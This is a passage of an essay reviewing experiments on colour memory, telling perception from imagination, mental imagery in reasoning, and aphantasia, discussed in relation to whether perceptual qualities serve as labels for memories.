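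The same data have other explanations. *Cognitive aging and verbal labeling in continuous visual memory* uses a model in which people remember some colours only as categories and others as specific shades. If every memory were one or the other, the average results could look hybrid although no single memory was. Bae and colleagues also could not rule out that people generally expect typical hues to be more common, which would bias their answers in the same directions even if they did not apply a category each time.

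The category component may not be the kind of concept used in thinking, either. It affected people's answers even when the square was in view and they had no need to memorise a word for it. *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli* describes two birds whose colour choices clustered more as the demands on their memory increased, presumably without the help of colour words. So the experiments support a combination of coarse and fine information, but they don't show whether the coarse part is the same concept BLUE that people use in reasoning.

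### Is short-term memory good enough?

Abath (2005), in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities*, used short-term memory to defend conceptualism against Raffman. Abath argued that schemas belong to long-term memory, whereas McDowell's account requires people to recognise a shade only for a short time after seeing it. While their short-term memory of the shade lasts, they can recognise it and think about it, so on Abath's view they have a concept of it, though they may lose the concept within a minute.

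Abath acknowledged that only direct tests could settle the matter, but relied on evidence about musical pitch. According to the psychologist Diana Deutsch, most listeners can easily tell whether two tones are the same or a semitone apart, even with six seconds of silence between them. But tones a semitone apart differ in frequency by about 6 per cent, and people can often hear differences of less than 1 per cent when one tone closely follows another. Deutsch's observation shows that people remember pitch well for several seconds, but not that they remember it as finely as they hear it.

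The colour experiment allows a rough version of Kelly's test. Suppose that someone sees a hue and, about a second later, has to choose between that hue and a decoy. Suppose also that what they remember varies around the true hue with a standard deviation of 13°, and that they choose whichever patch is closer to what they remember. If we ignore the drift towards category centres, they will be right

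- 56 per cent of the time if the decoy is 4° away;
- 84 per cent of the time if it is 26° away;
- 98 per cent of the time if it is 52° away.

A difference of 4° is probably near the limit of what people can see side by side, while 52° is almost the average width of a category if six categories cover the circle. The percentages are a little low because people's answers varied even when they could see the square. Removing that variation raises the first to about 58 per cent and the second to about 92 per cent.

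So people relying on short-term memory pass Kelly's test for moderate differences but fail it for the finest ones. Abath was right that people can recognise shades for which they have no lasting category. But McDowell needed a concept for every shade that people experience, and when the differences are finest, people's recognition is little better than guessing. Conceptualists would do better to reject the re-identification condition, as Speaks did, than to try to meet it.

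The labelling hypothesis requires only a memory that is finer than the concept. If the colour wheel were divided into six equal categories, someone who remembered only a hue's category and always chose its centre would be off by 15° on average. The participants' answers drifted by only 5.6°. Someone who used twelve finer concepts, such as GREENISH BLUE, would be off by 7.5°, which is not much worse. But their answers should then have clustered around twelve points on the wheel, whereas the model fitted the participants' answers slightly better with four categories than with six. This counts against the idea that people had memorised a more exact description.

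The hour between breakfast and the bus is much longer than a second, but in 2013 Brady and colleagues reported that long-term visual memory for colour has the same limit on its precision as working memory, though people forget many colours altogether. Newly learnt categories also influence memory. In *Object Feature Memory Is Distorted by Category Structure*, 85 people learned categories of unfamiliar objects and remembered the colours of the objects' parts as closer to the category average than they really were. After an hour, the woman may well remember a colour that is more specific than RED but more typical than the mug's actual colour.

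None of these experiments separates keeping a detail from feeling it. Everyone in the colour study had normal colour vision and saw the squares, so they had both the information and the experience. People who choose a hue from a wheel may recall how the square looked and compare the hues with that. Or they may have an unfelt record of the hue and find that one place on the wheel seems right. The model of Bae and colleagues fits both explanations equally well, because it includes only a category, an inexact value for the hue and a rule for combining them.

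## Experiments on telling perception, memory and imagination apart

On the bus, the woman wonders whether she saw the mug on the kitchen table or only meant to put it there. The concepts RED, MUG and TABLE fit both possibilities, so she cannot use them to decide. Psychologists call her task reality monitoring, which means telling what one perceived from what one imagined. It is part of source monitoring, which also includes judging, for example, whether one saw something or only heard about it. If people make these judgements by checking how much a memory looks or sounds like perception, then some process detects the qualities of memories, as the labelling hypothesis requires.

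### Memories without tags

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published the most influential account of reality monitoring in 1981. Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended it to other kinds of source in 1993. On this account, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, explain, a memory has no tag that gives its origin. People infer the origin from the features of the memory, which include

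- the time and place of the event;
- sensory detail, such as colour or pitch;
- meaning and emotion;
- traces of mental work, such as reasoning or an effort to picture something.

Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail, more detail about the setting and fewer traces of mental work than memories of imagined events.

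Dessalles and Zalla cite this research in support of labels, although Johnson and her colleagues deny that memories have any. The two groups mean different things by the word. Johnson's group deny that a memory comes with a tag specifying its source. Dessalles and Zalla's labels are qualities that the memory has anyway. A later process has to infer the source from them, much as someone might guess from the sand in a suitcase that its owner has been to the beach, and the inference can be wrong.

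A small calculation shows how the features might combine. Suppose that 60 per cent of the woman's memories of things she saw include a clear colour, but only 20 per cent of her memories of things she imagined. If she has equally many of each, the odds that a memory with a clear colour came from sight are 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. Suppose the memory also contains a trace of effort, which occurs in 10 per cent of her memories of things seen and 40 per cent of her memories of things imagined. This divides the odds by four. They are now 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent, so she should lean slightly towards having imagined it. (The calculation treats the two cues as independent.)

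People usually make such judgements quickly and without deliberation, but they can also reason about them. For example, a remembered journey becomes more credible if they find a train ticket in a coat pocket, and less credible if a friend who was there remembers it differently.

In 1988 Johnson, Mary Ann Foley, Aurora Suengas and Raye tested the account on memories from people's own lives. Participants recalled real events, such as a visit to the dentist, and imagined ones, such as dreams and fantasies, and rated each memory on a 39-item questionnaire. They gave real events higher ratings for sensory detail, information about time and place, and connections with other memories. The differences were larger for recent events than for childhood ones. In a second study, people explained how they knew whether an event had happened. For real events they tended to mention sensory detail, the setting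 and other memories that fitted, while for imagined events they were more likely to give an argument, such as that the event could not have happened.

These results fit the account, but the participants already knew which events were real. They may have rated real events as more detailed because they expected them to be, and their explanations may have been justifications they thought of afterwards.

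Thinking about a memory also changes it. In another 1988 study, Suengas and Johnson had people do some simple activities, such as wrapping a parcel, and imagine others. People who then went over how an event had looked and sounded kept more of its sensory detail than people who went over their thoughts and feelings. So if the woman keeps picturing the mug she meant to put on the table, the image could stay clear enough for her to mistake it later for something she saw.

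### Changing what people imagine

Researchers can test whether people use sensory detail to tell perception from imagination by varying the detail and seeing whether people's judgements change. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded people tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others. Some concentrated on a few of each fruit's sensory qualities, and others on many. A week later they read twelve fruit names and said which fruits they had tasted, which they had imagined tasting and which were new. People who had concentrated on a few qualities were accurate about both the tasted and the imagined fruits, but those who had concentrated on many tended to think they had tasted the imagined ones.

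The concept PEAR is the same however richly someone imagines a pear, so this is some evidence that detail, and not only the main concept, affects judgement. But people who attended to many qualities may also have applied more concepts, such as SWEET, GRAINY and JUICY, and remembered those.

An experiment by Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) is harder to explain in this way. People heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to confuse the two if they had imagined the words in the speaker's voice than in their own. The kind of words was the same in both cases, but the way they sounded in the imagination differed. Someone who remembered only the thought "I imagined this in her voice" should have had no trouble telling the imagined words from the heard ones.

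Garrison and colleagues found a similar effect with familiar pairs of words, such as "Laurel and Hardy". Their 45 participants saw or heard some pairs in full and had to supply the second word of others. They then said each pair aloud or silently. Participants were worse at remembering which words they had supplied when they had heard the pairs than when they had seen them, presumably because inner speech is more like hearing than reading. They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

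Other memories can interfere too. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to believe they had seen an imagined object if it looked like something they had really seen, as a lollipop looks like a magnifying glass. The more such lookalikes they had seen, the more mistakes they made. This suggests that particular shapes matter, not just the overall amount of detail. But people also made more mistakes when the two objects were related in meaning, so concepts contribute to the confusion.

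Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, studied what happens when people hear an event and also picture it, such as hearing a dog bark and picturing the dog. People were more likely to believe falsely that they had seen an event if they had both heard and pictured it than if they had only heard it, only pictured it, or imagined both the sight and the sound. The real sound seems to have made the imagined sight more convincing.

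This finding fits poorly with Dessalles and Zalla's suggestion that the structure of each sense's qualities helps to identify where information came from. A bark is heard, so it should not be evidence of having seen a dog, but participants apparently treated it as evidence. They made fewer mistakes when they considered the possible sources or examined their memories more carefully, and their false memories differed on average from their true ones in felt qualities. The memories therefore contained useful information that participants did not always use.

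Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997), in *Evaluating characteristics of false memories*, reported a similar result for words. People who hear a list of related words often later claim to have heard another related word that was not on it. When asked about these false memories, people reported less detail of sound, and fewer remembered feelings and reactions, than they did for words they had heard. They had still accepted the false memories as real, so a difference that could have served as a label often failed to affect their judgement.

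### Effort and ease

An image that takes work to produce should be easier to recognise later as imagined, since the memory will contain traces of the work. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) tested this with unfamiliar symmetrical shapes cut in half. Some shapes had matching left and right halves, and others had matching tops and bottoms. In the first experiment, 24 people imagined the missing halves and rated the difficulty from 1 to 5. They found left-right shapes easier, rating them 1.86 on average, compared with 2.50 for top-bottom shapes. The researchers made both kinds from the same shapes by turning them 90 degrees, so the shapes could not explain the difference.

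In the main experiment, 96 other people each saw eight whole shapes and eight half-shapes, for five seconds apiece, and rated how complex they were. Only half of the participants had to imagine each half-shape as complete before rating it. Everyone then took a surprise test with whole shapes, and said whether they had seen each one whole, seen half of it or not seen it at all.

Imagining the missing half did not affect how well people recognised the shapes, but it did affect how accurately they remembered whether they had seen them whole. People who had imagined the missing halves of left-right shapes were right about this for 67 per cent of the shapes they recognised, compared with about three-quarters in the other three groups. Those who had imagined the harder top-bottom completions did as well as those who had imagined nothing. Finke and colleagues suggest that remembering the effort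 helped them enough to offset any confusion caused by the image.

They acknowledge that the easier images may also have been more detailed, so sensory detail rather than lack of effort might have caused the confusion. They also describe an earlier study in which real dreams were harder to tell from perceived events than dreams people had made up on purpose. Real dreams come without effort, but they may also be more vivid.

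Ease of processing can also make something seem familiar, as Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby argued. In a 1989 experiment they ran with two colleagues, people read a list of non-famous names. A day later, they were more likely to think these names were famous than other non-famous names they had not read. Reading a name once made it easier to process, and people took this ease as a sign of fame because they had forgotten the list. When they were tested immediately, they remembered where they had read the names and did not make this mistake.

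In the same year Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse flashed a word just before people judged whether it had been on an earlier list. People became more likely to say they had studied the word if the flash was too brief to notice, but less likely if they noticed it, presumably because they then had another explanation for why the word was easy to read. Ease of reading therefore acts as a cue to the past, which people interpret differently depending on what else they know. But unlike the look of a red mug, the feeling that a word is familiar need not have any colour, shape or sound of its own.

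### Perky's hidden pictures

People can also have trouble telling imagination from perception while they are looking at something. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a place on a wall and imagine various objects there. Without telling them, she projected faint pictures of the same objects onto the wall. None of the participants noticed that the pictures were real, although some remarked that they would have taken what they saw for reality if they had not known they were imagining it.

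The result bears on a dispute between two Scottish philosophers. According to Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, David Hume held in the eighteenth century that people take vivid appearances to be real and fainter ones to be imaginary. Thomas Reid objected that sensation, memory and imagination would then differ only in degree, which he thought was nonsense. Reeves agrees that vividness cannot be the only thing that matters, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and move their images around at will.

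Later researchers used the term "Perky effect" for a slightly different finding, that imagining something makes it harder to see a faint stimulus. In experiments by Sydney Segal and Vincent Fusella, forming a visual image reduced people's sensitivity (*d′*) to a visual stimulus from 2.74 to 1.70. *d′* is the difference between the average internal signal with and without the stimulus, in units of the signal's random variation. For someone with no bias towards either answer, this is roughly a drop from 91 to 80 per cent correct.

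Distraction does not seem to be the reason imagery makes stimuli harder to detect. In studies by Catherine Craver-Lemley and Reeves, the effect lasted for four or five seconds after people had cleared the image from their minds, and it disappeared if they imagined the object behind the target instead of on top of it. In other experiments, images made stimuli easier to detect. To explain both results, Reeves proposes that a matching image strengthens the signal but also adds random variation, which grows with the signal. On this account, imagery helps when a stimulus is very hard to see and hinders when it is easier to see.

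### Adding imagination to perception

Attempts to repeat Perky's experiment have had mixed results. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined* (2023) reports that some gave each person many trials, and people tend to change their answers once they know what an experiment is about. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by recruiting people online and giving each of them only one trial that mattered. Their analysis included 611 people in two experiments.

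Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating, a patch of stripes tilted to the left or right. After each attempt, they rated how vivid their image was from 1 (not vivid at all) to 5 (as vivid as really seeing it). In the first experiment, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise on the tenth attempt, faint enough to be hard to see. It had the tilt they were imagining for 146 people and the opposite tilt for the other 126. Participants rated their image as usual, and only after that said whether a real grating had been on the screen.

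Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. In these models, *X* is the strength of the signal from the screen and *V* is the strength of the mental image. *P* is the strength people use to judge whether a grating is there, *I* is the vividness they report, and α is the weight of the signal from the screen.

- If perception and imagination stay separate, *P* = *X* and *I* = *V*.
- If people discount whatever they are trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, *P* = α*X* − *V* and *I* = *V*.
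- If perception and imagination mix, *P* = *I* = *V* + α*X*.

In each model, a person judges the grating to be real if *P* is greater than a threshold, *T*, which Dijkstra and Fleming set at 2.5. Here are three single trials under the mixing model, with α = 1:

| Trial | *V* | *X* | *P* | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak image, nothing on the screen | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | Imagined |
| Weak image, matching grating on the screen | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | Real |
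| Vivid image, nothing on the screen | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | Real |

The last two trials produce the same strength, so a person who relied on strength alone could not tell them apart. If people instead discounted what they were imagining, the second trial would give 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8, and they would miss the grating. A real grating with the opposite tilt does not add to the imagined one, so the two strengths would stay at 1.8 and 1.0, both below the threshold.

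The results mostly fitted the mixing model. When the tilts matched, 41 per cent of people judged the grating to be real, compared with 25 per cent when the tilts differed. In the matching condition, people who thought the grating was real had rated their imagery as more vivid (3.1 on average) than those who thought they had imagined it (2.2).

Some people may have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake, so no grating appeared in the second experiment. About 12 per cent of the 339 participants still said that there had been one, and they had rated the vividness of their images at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.3 for the others. People who mistake an image for something real also seem unable to detect the mistake from how sure they feel, as Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) reported in a later paper, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

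The comparison between 41 and 25 per cent is weaker than it looks, because Dijkstra and Fleming left out 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. When the tilts did not match, the wrong tilt was the one the person had imagined. The exclusion therefore removed some people who had mistaken imagination for perception, which lowered the 25 per cent figure. The vividness results do not depend on this comparison.

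The model also predicts the direction of effects better than their size. Its threshold equals the average strength of an image, so it predicts that about half of all people will report a grating when there isn't one, but only 12 per cent did.

People may not all have the same threshold for judging an image to be real. In the matching condition, those who judged the grating to be real had rated their earlier images at 2.1 and rated their last one a full point higher. Those who judged it to be imagined had rated their earlier images at 2.5 and their last one at 2.2. If everyone had the same threshold, people with more vivid imagery should have been more likely to say "real", but they were less likely to. The figures make more sense if people compare an image with what their own imagery is usually like.

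Varying thresholds could also explain Perky's result. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that few people in 1910 would have expected a hidden projector, so they may have needed a much stronger signal to believe a picture was real. They also consider the possibility that the result was a fluke because Perky tested too few people. Reeves's theory could also explain why Perky's result differed from the 2023 one, since he expects imagery to help near the limit of what people can see, and the 2023 gratings were near that limit.

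### A signal in the fusiform gyrus

If imagery and perception add up, some part of the brain should respond to their total. Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. As Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes, people in the scanner imagined left- or right-tilted stripes while looking at a screen of static, and said on each trial whether they saw real stripes. Real stripes appeared on half the trials. People reported stripes more often when they were imagining the tilt they were looking for, even if the screen showed only static.

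The fusiform gyrus is a ridge on the underside of the brain that responds to both seen and imagined things. Its activity reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and fluctuations in this activity predicted on which trials people would confuse the two. Activity in a network of frontal regions instead reflected the yes-or-no judgement. The researchers think one of these regions, the anterior insula, compares the signal from the fusiform gyrus with a threshold.

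These people knew that real stripes might appear, so the study lacked the main advantage of the 2023 experiments. The evidence is also correlational. Dijkstra told Scientific American that the next step, which is technically very difficult, is to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether this makes things seem more or less real. Strength also cannot be all that matters outside the laboratory. Dijkstra points out that someone who pictures a pink elephant extremely vividly will probably still not think it is real, because they know pink elephants don't exist.

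The 2023 paper also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who had rated how vivid their mental images were and how clearly they saw briefly shown pictures. Activity in the same frontal regions varied with both ratings. A computer program trained to tell high from low ratings in one task was right only 52 or 53 per cent of the time in the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the brain may use a shared code for the strength of seen and imagined things, but the evidence is not strong.

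### Why detail and control are not enough

The brain probably does not keep imagination in a separate system, although that would be simpler because it could then never confuse imagination with perception. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* To imagine whether a sofa will go through a door and get a useful answer, someone needs what they have learnt from seeing objects turn and move. A separate system would have to duplicate all of that knowledge. Copying just the image of the sofa would not help, just as a photograph of a video game cannot show what will happen next, because it does not contain the rules of the game. Imagining with the perceptual system itself is more efficient, but the brain then has to work out whether the activity in that system comes from the world.

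Rich detail is one possible clue that an experience is perception, since people often leave details out when they imagine. It is not a sure sign, because imagination can be detailed too. Someone checking whether a sofa fits does not need its colour but may imagine it anyway, and for some purposes imagination needs fine detail. Someone who gets food poisoning should avoid other foods that taste or look similar, and to recognise these they need to remember more than the general kind of food. This is close to Dessalles and Zalla's argument about learning what is edible. An imagined meal can therefore include many of the details that would make it resemble a real one.

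A sense of control is another possible clue. People usually form images on purpose, whereas they cannot choose what colour a mug looks. But images sometimes come to mind involuntarily, and people also have some control over perception because they can direct their attention. If the woman stares at the mug's handle, she affects what happens in her visual system, but she is not imagining the handle.

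Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain must weigh both clues and adjust to the task. Their account of present experience is much like the one Johnson and her colleagues proposed for memory.

### Vividness or a dedicated signal

Researchers disagree about which signal the frontal regions use. Stephen Fleming and Nadine Dijkstra think the main cue is how vivid the sensory representation is. Hakwan Lau thinks the brain has a dedicated signal for whether sensory activity reflects reality. Both sides hold higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a sensory state becomes conscious when a further process represents or evaluates it.

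The 2025 result does not decide between the two sides. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) describes it as showing that higher brain regions monitor specific signals in the fusiform gyrus, which either side could accept. Recordings from single neurons do not settle the matter either. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses a study by Wadia and colleagues of the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus. Perception and imagery shared about 40 per cent of the neurons, but a computer program needed only a few neurons to tell seen objects from imagined ones. Fleming and Dijkstra say it is not yet clear whether the program relied on how strongly the neurons fired or on some other difference.

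*How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a more direct test, part of an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments. The researchers used two existing sets of brain scans to look for regions whose activity differs between perception and imagination, regardless of what the person is seeing or imagining. They found candidates in the frontal and parietal cortex and in the left visual cortex. They have not yet tested whether any of these regions contains a reality signal that is independent of vividness.

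Lau's view is the less favourable one for the labelling hypothesis. A dedicated signal would resemble the header that Dessalles and Zalla thought evolution could not have produced. If the woman's brain marked the mug as real when she saw it, and the mark lasted, she would not need the mug's look to know she had seen it. Johnson's memory experiments make such a lasting mark unlikely, since people who had one should not be misled by whose voice they imagined. But the brain could use a dedicated signal at the time and then lose it.

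On the vividness view, people do use a property of the sensory representation, its strength, but strength is a single quantity and so provides few labels. It could help the woman decide that she saw a mug, but not which of two red mugs she saw. Strength resembles a value label in this way, although it grades how real something is rather than how good or bad it is.

Particular qualities still matter before the strength of a signal does. In the mixing model, an image adds to a real grating only if their tilts match, so the brain has to keep track of each signal's tilt. The experiments with voices and lookalike objects suggest that particular qualities matter for memory too. These experiments are better evidence for perceptual labels than the reality threshold is, but they test only whether people can tell seen or heard things from imagined ones, which is a small part of what the labels are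 supposed to do.

Sensory strength, which is a level of brain activity, also differs from felt vividness, which is how an image seems to the person who has it. The mixing model makes them equal by definition, because it uses the same number for the judgement and the vividness rating. But the brain could use the activity to produce both the judgement and the rating without the feeling contributing to either. Jacoby and Whitehouse's flashed words show that a cue can change people's judgements when they have not noticed where it came from.

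People's judgement of an experience can differ from how it feels in other cases too. Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming although the dream feels real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants may also have experienced the pictures as real but concluded that they were imaginary, because they could think of no other explanation. In both cases, people seem to use what they know to overrule the feeling that the experience is real. But the sensory signal was presumably strong as well, so they could equally have been overruling the signal.

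## Reasoning and remembering with and without mental images

The look of the mug could help the woman tell a real memory from an imagined one without helping her draw a conclusion. Some psychologists test whether reasoning and remembering use such detail by giving people problems that do or do not call up mental pictures. Others compare people who have mental pictures with people who have none.

### When pictures slow people down

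An influential study from 1965 suggested that people work out which of three people is tallest by picturing them side by side and reading off the answer. Later experiments disagreed about whether problems that are easy to picture are also easier to solve. Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis*, attributed this disagreement to a confusion between visual images and spatial representations. A visual image includes colours, shapes and textures, while a spatial representation gives only the arrangement of things, and a person can have one without being aware of any picture. Knauff and Johnson-Laird proposed that visual images slow reasoning when they contain nothing relevant to the inference, which is the visual impedance effect they had first reported in 2002.

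One of their problems concerns three animals. A dog is cleaner than a cat, an ape is dirtier than that cat, and the question is whether the dog has to be cleaner than the ape. One can solve it like this:

1. Turn the second statement round, so that the cat is cleaner than the ape.
2. Put the animals in order from cleanest to dirtiest: dog, cat, ape.
3. Check whether the dog comes before the ape. It does, so the conclusion follows.

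Only the order of the animals matters, so someone who pictures a cat caked in mud has a lot of detail that doesn't help and still has to work out where the cat comes in the order. The logic is the same if the animals differ in how smart they are, but there is no obvious picture. When one animal is above another, the picture also shows the order.

Knauff and Johnson-Laird had students rate how easily various relations brought to mind a picture or a spatial layout. They then gave 24 other people 32 problems of this type. The average times for correct answers were:

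| Type of relation | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial but hard to picture | further north | 3.5 seconds |
| Spatial and easy to picture | above | 3.7 seconds |
| Neither | smarter | 3.8 seconds |
| Easy to picture but not spatial | cleaner | 4.5 seconds |

Only the last type differed reliably from the others. People made about the same number of mistakes with each type. In another experiment, which used "if … then" problems, people took 3.4 seconds with relations like *cleaner* and 2.6 seconds with relations like *smarter*.

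Brain scans of 12 men suggested that relations like *cleaner* call up pictures. The men heard the problems, and only these relations activated V2, an early visual area. But the men were only about a tenth of a second slower on these problems, a difference that could have been due to chance. The experiments also used few relations of this type, mainly *cleaner*, *dirtier*, *fatter* and *thinner*, so something else about these words might have slowed people down.

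People blind from birth provide a test, because they have no visual images that could slow their reasoning. Knauff and May, in *Visual Imagery in Deductive Reasoning*, read similar problems to 24 sighted students, 30 sighted students in blindfolds and 10 people who were blind from birth or early infancy. The sighted students got 87 per cent of the *cleaner* type right and 95 per cent of the *smarter* type. The blindfolded students got 87 and 93 per cent, so the effect did not come from trying to picture one thing while looking at another. The blind participants got 75 and 74 per cent. Most said they had placed the animals on a scale, for example of dirtiness, rather than using visual images.

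These results fit the hypothesis, but only ten blind people took part. Together they attempted 80 problems of each type, eight per person, so a drop in accuracy as large as the sighted students' would have meant only about six more wrong answers. The blind participants also took about five seconds per problem, compared with about one second for the students, and may have approached the task differently. Among the sighted students, the effect appeared in accuracy this time, and the differences in speed were not reliable.

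The visual impedance effect counts against the idea that qualitative detail generally helps people deduce things. It threatens the labelling hypothesis less, because the words *dog*, *cat* and *ape* already distinguish the animals, so no perceptual label is needed. By contrast, the exact red is relevant if the woman has to work out whether a scarf will match her mug. The effect is also a problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that mental pictures merely accompany reasoning, since a picture that slows someone down affects their reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that something that merely accompanies reasoning can still be distracting.

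### People who have no mental images

People with aphantasia, about 4 per cent of the population, can see but have little or no voluntary mental imagery. They are a better comparison than blind people, who lack visual information as well as visual images. Suppose the woman's brother has aphantasia. He saw the same orange-red mug at breakfast, but on the bus he cannot picture it. If he can still choose a matching scarf, choosing it does not require a felt image.

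Researchers usually identify aphantasia using the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, described in *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026). People picture four scenes, such as a sunrise, and rate 16 details from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal sight), so total scores run from 16 to 80. Some researchers count only people who score below 24 as having aphantasia, while others use a limit of 32, so some groups classed as aphantasic include people with faint images.

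People may misjudge their own imagery, so some researchers also test it using binocular rivalry. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time, and they are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues, 2024), people with typical imagery saw the picture they had imagined on 61 per cent of trials, while people with aphantasia did so on 53 per cent, which was not reliably better than chance.

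If mental pictures cause the visual impedance effect, people with aphantasia should not show it. Damien Le Clézio, Maël Delem and colleagues tested this in *The impact of mental images on reasoning* (2026). According to Aphantasia Network's *Do Mental Pictures Slow Reasoning Down?* (2026), 57 people with typical imagery and 47 with aphantasia each solved 27 problems online. Those with typical imagery took about 2.4 seconds longer over relations like *cleaner* than over other relations. The difference was about 1.7 seconds for those with aphantasia, but the evidence did not clearly show whether they had slowed down at all.

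Of the 47 people, 30 had no visual imagery and 17 had faint imagery. Aphantasia Network's *When Mental Images Get in the Way* reports that the first group slowed down by 1.3 seconds and the second by 2.2 seconds. The group with faint imagery would be expected to slow down more if mental images were the cause, but the differences were uncertain. The article also calls aphantasia a "hidden advantage" in reasoning, which overstates the evidence. If people with no imagery do slow down by more than a second, something other than mental images must be partly responsible.

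### Comparing things from memory

In *Probing the unimaginable*, Liu and Bartolomeo (2023) tested 44 people with aphantasia, 42 with typical imagery and 31 with unusually vivid imagery. Participants had to imagine two things, such as a beaver and a fox, and say which was longer. Other questions were about colour, such as whether strawberries or cherries are a darker red. People with aphantasia were as accurate as the others but slower at everything except questions about space.

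Liu and Bartolomeo suggested that people with aphantasia may form images good enough for the task without experiencing them, and that the missing experience slows them down. But the participants with aphantasia were also slower to make the same kinds of judgement about things they could perceive, so the lack of an image cannot be the whole explanation. Being told to imagine something for two seconds might also slow a person who cannot do it.

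In *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, Suggate, Milton and Tree (2026) asked 48 people with aphantasia and 95 without it to answer 68 questions about sights, sounds and textures, such as whether a lemon or an avocado is rounder. They did not tell people to imagine anything. People with aphantasia got 96 per cent right and the others 93 per cent. People with aphantasia took 1.85 seconds on average and the others 1.78, but this difference was not reliable when people's averages were compared. The largest gap in accuracy was for texture, where people with aphantasia got 96 per cent right and the others 90 per cent.

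When Suggate and colleagues asked participants how they had done the task, 71 per cent of those without aphantasia described using imagery, compared with 16 per cent of those with it. About half of those with aphantasia described reasoning from facts. So most people use images for such questions, or believe they do, but others manage just as well without them. The aphantasia group's small advantage may have had other causes. For instance, more of that group had postgraduate degrees, although education did not predict performance in the analysis.

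Facts may be enough to compare a lemon with an avocado, but a person is less likely to have memorised facts about exact shades. Thorudottir, Asgeirsson and Sigurdardottir (2025) expected people with weak imagery to be worse at recalling details such as the colours of objects, but found no such link, as they report in *Visual imagery vividness appears to be independent of perceptual and memory precision*. Jacobs and colleagues found some contrary evidence in a single person with aphantasia, who did as well as others on a visual memory task until it required high precision. The woman's brother might therefore do well with most scarves but have trouble with two very similar reds.

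### Images that nobody feels

People might also use perceptual information without noticing. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) tested this with 30 people with aphantasia and 29 without. Participants saw the name of a thing, such as *bull*, then a second word, such as *horns*, and said whether the second word named a physical part of that thing.

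The difficulty depended on the pairs for which the right answer was "no". For some participants, these were unrelated words, such as *apple* and *cloud*, so they could answer by checking whether the two words went together. For others, the "no" pairs were related, such as *banana* and *chimpanzee*, so this shortcut failed and they had to think about what the thing was like. According to Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols, they would do this by partly re-enacting the experience of seeing it.

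People took 956 milliseconds to confirm real parts when the "no" pairs were related and 819 milliseconds when they were not. People with and without aphantasia did not differ reliably. In both groups, when the shortcut failed, response times depended partly on how the thing looks. For example, people were quicker to confirm a part that other volunteers had noticed in their first mental image of the thing.

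Speed and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia unconsciously simulate how things look. If so, perceptual detail affects their thinking although they do not feel it. But the perceptual ratings explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in response times. Parts that are prominent in an image may also be prominent in what people know about the thing. Each combination of group and condition also had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

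### Memories and imagined disasters

Larger differences appear when people remember their own lives. Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues interviewed 14 people with aphantasia and 16 without it about particular events from their past. Those with aphantasia gave 26 details on average, compared with 38 for the others. They gave fewer details of the event itself, such as what happened, how things looked and how they felt, but about as many general facts and other remarks. They were also much less confident in their memories. When they recalled events in a brain scanner, they described the memory as vivid on 20 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for the others.

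The labelling hypothesis predicts something like this lower confidence, because if people use the look of a memory to judge whether it is genuine, those whose memories have no look should be less sure of them. But the interviewers counted details without checking whether they were true, so the lower confidence might have been justified. People with aphantasia also gave fewer details of time and place, which need not involve any picture. They may have a broader difficulty with remembering events, of which the missing images are one part. Their hippocampus, which is important for detailed memories, was less active in the scanner.

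On tests with right and wrong answers, people with and without mental images may differ more in confidence than in memory. The psychologist Duckett said in a talk for the Aphantasia Network (2025) that people with aphantasia generally do as well as others on memory tasks, but seem to believe that their memories are worse. If that is right, having an image affects how people assess a memory more than what they can retrieve from it, and the image could still serve as a label in this way. Alternatively, people with aphantasia may hear others describe vivid memories and conclude that their own must be poor.

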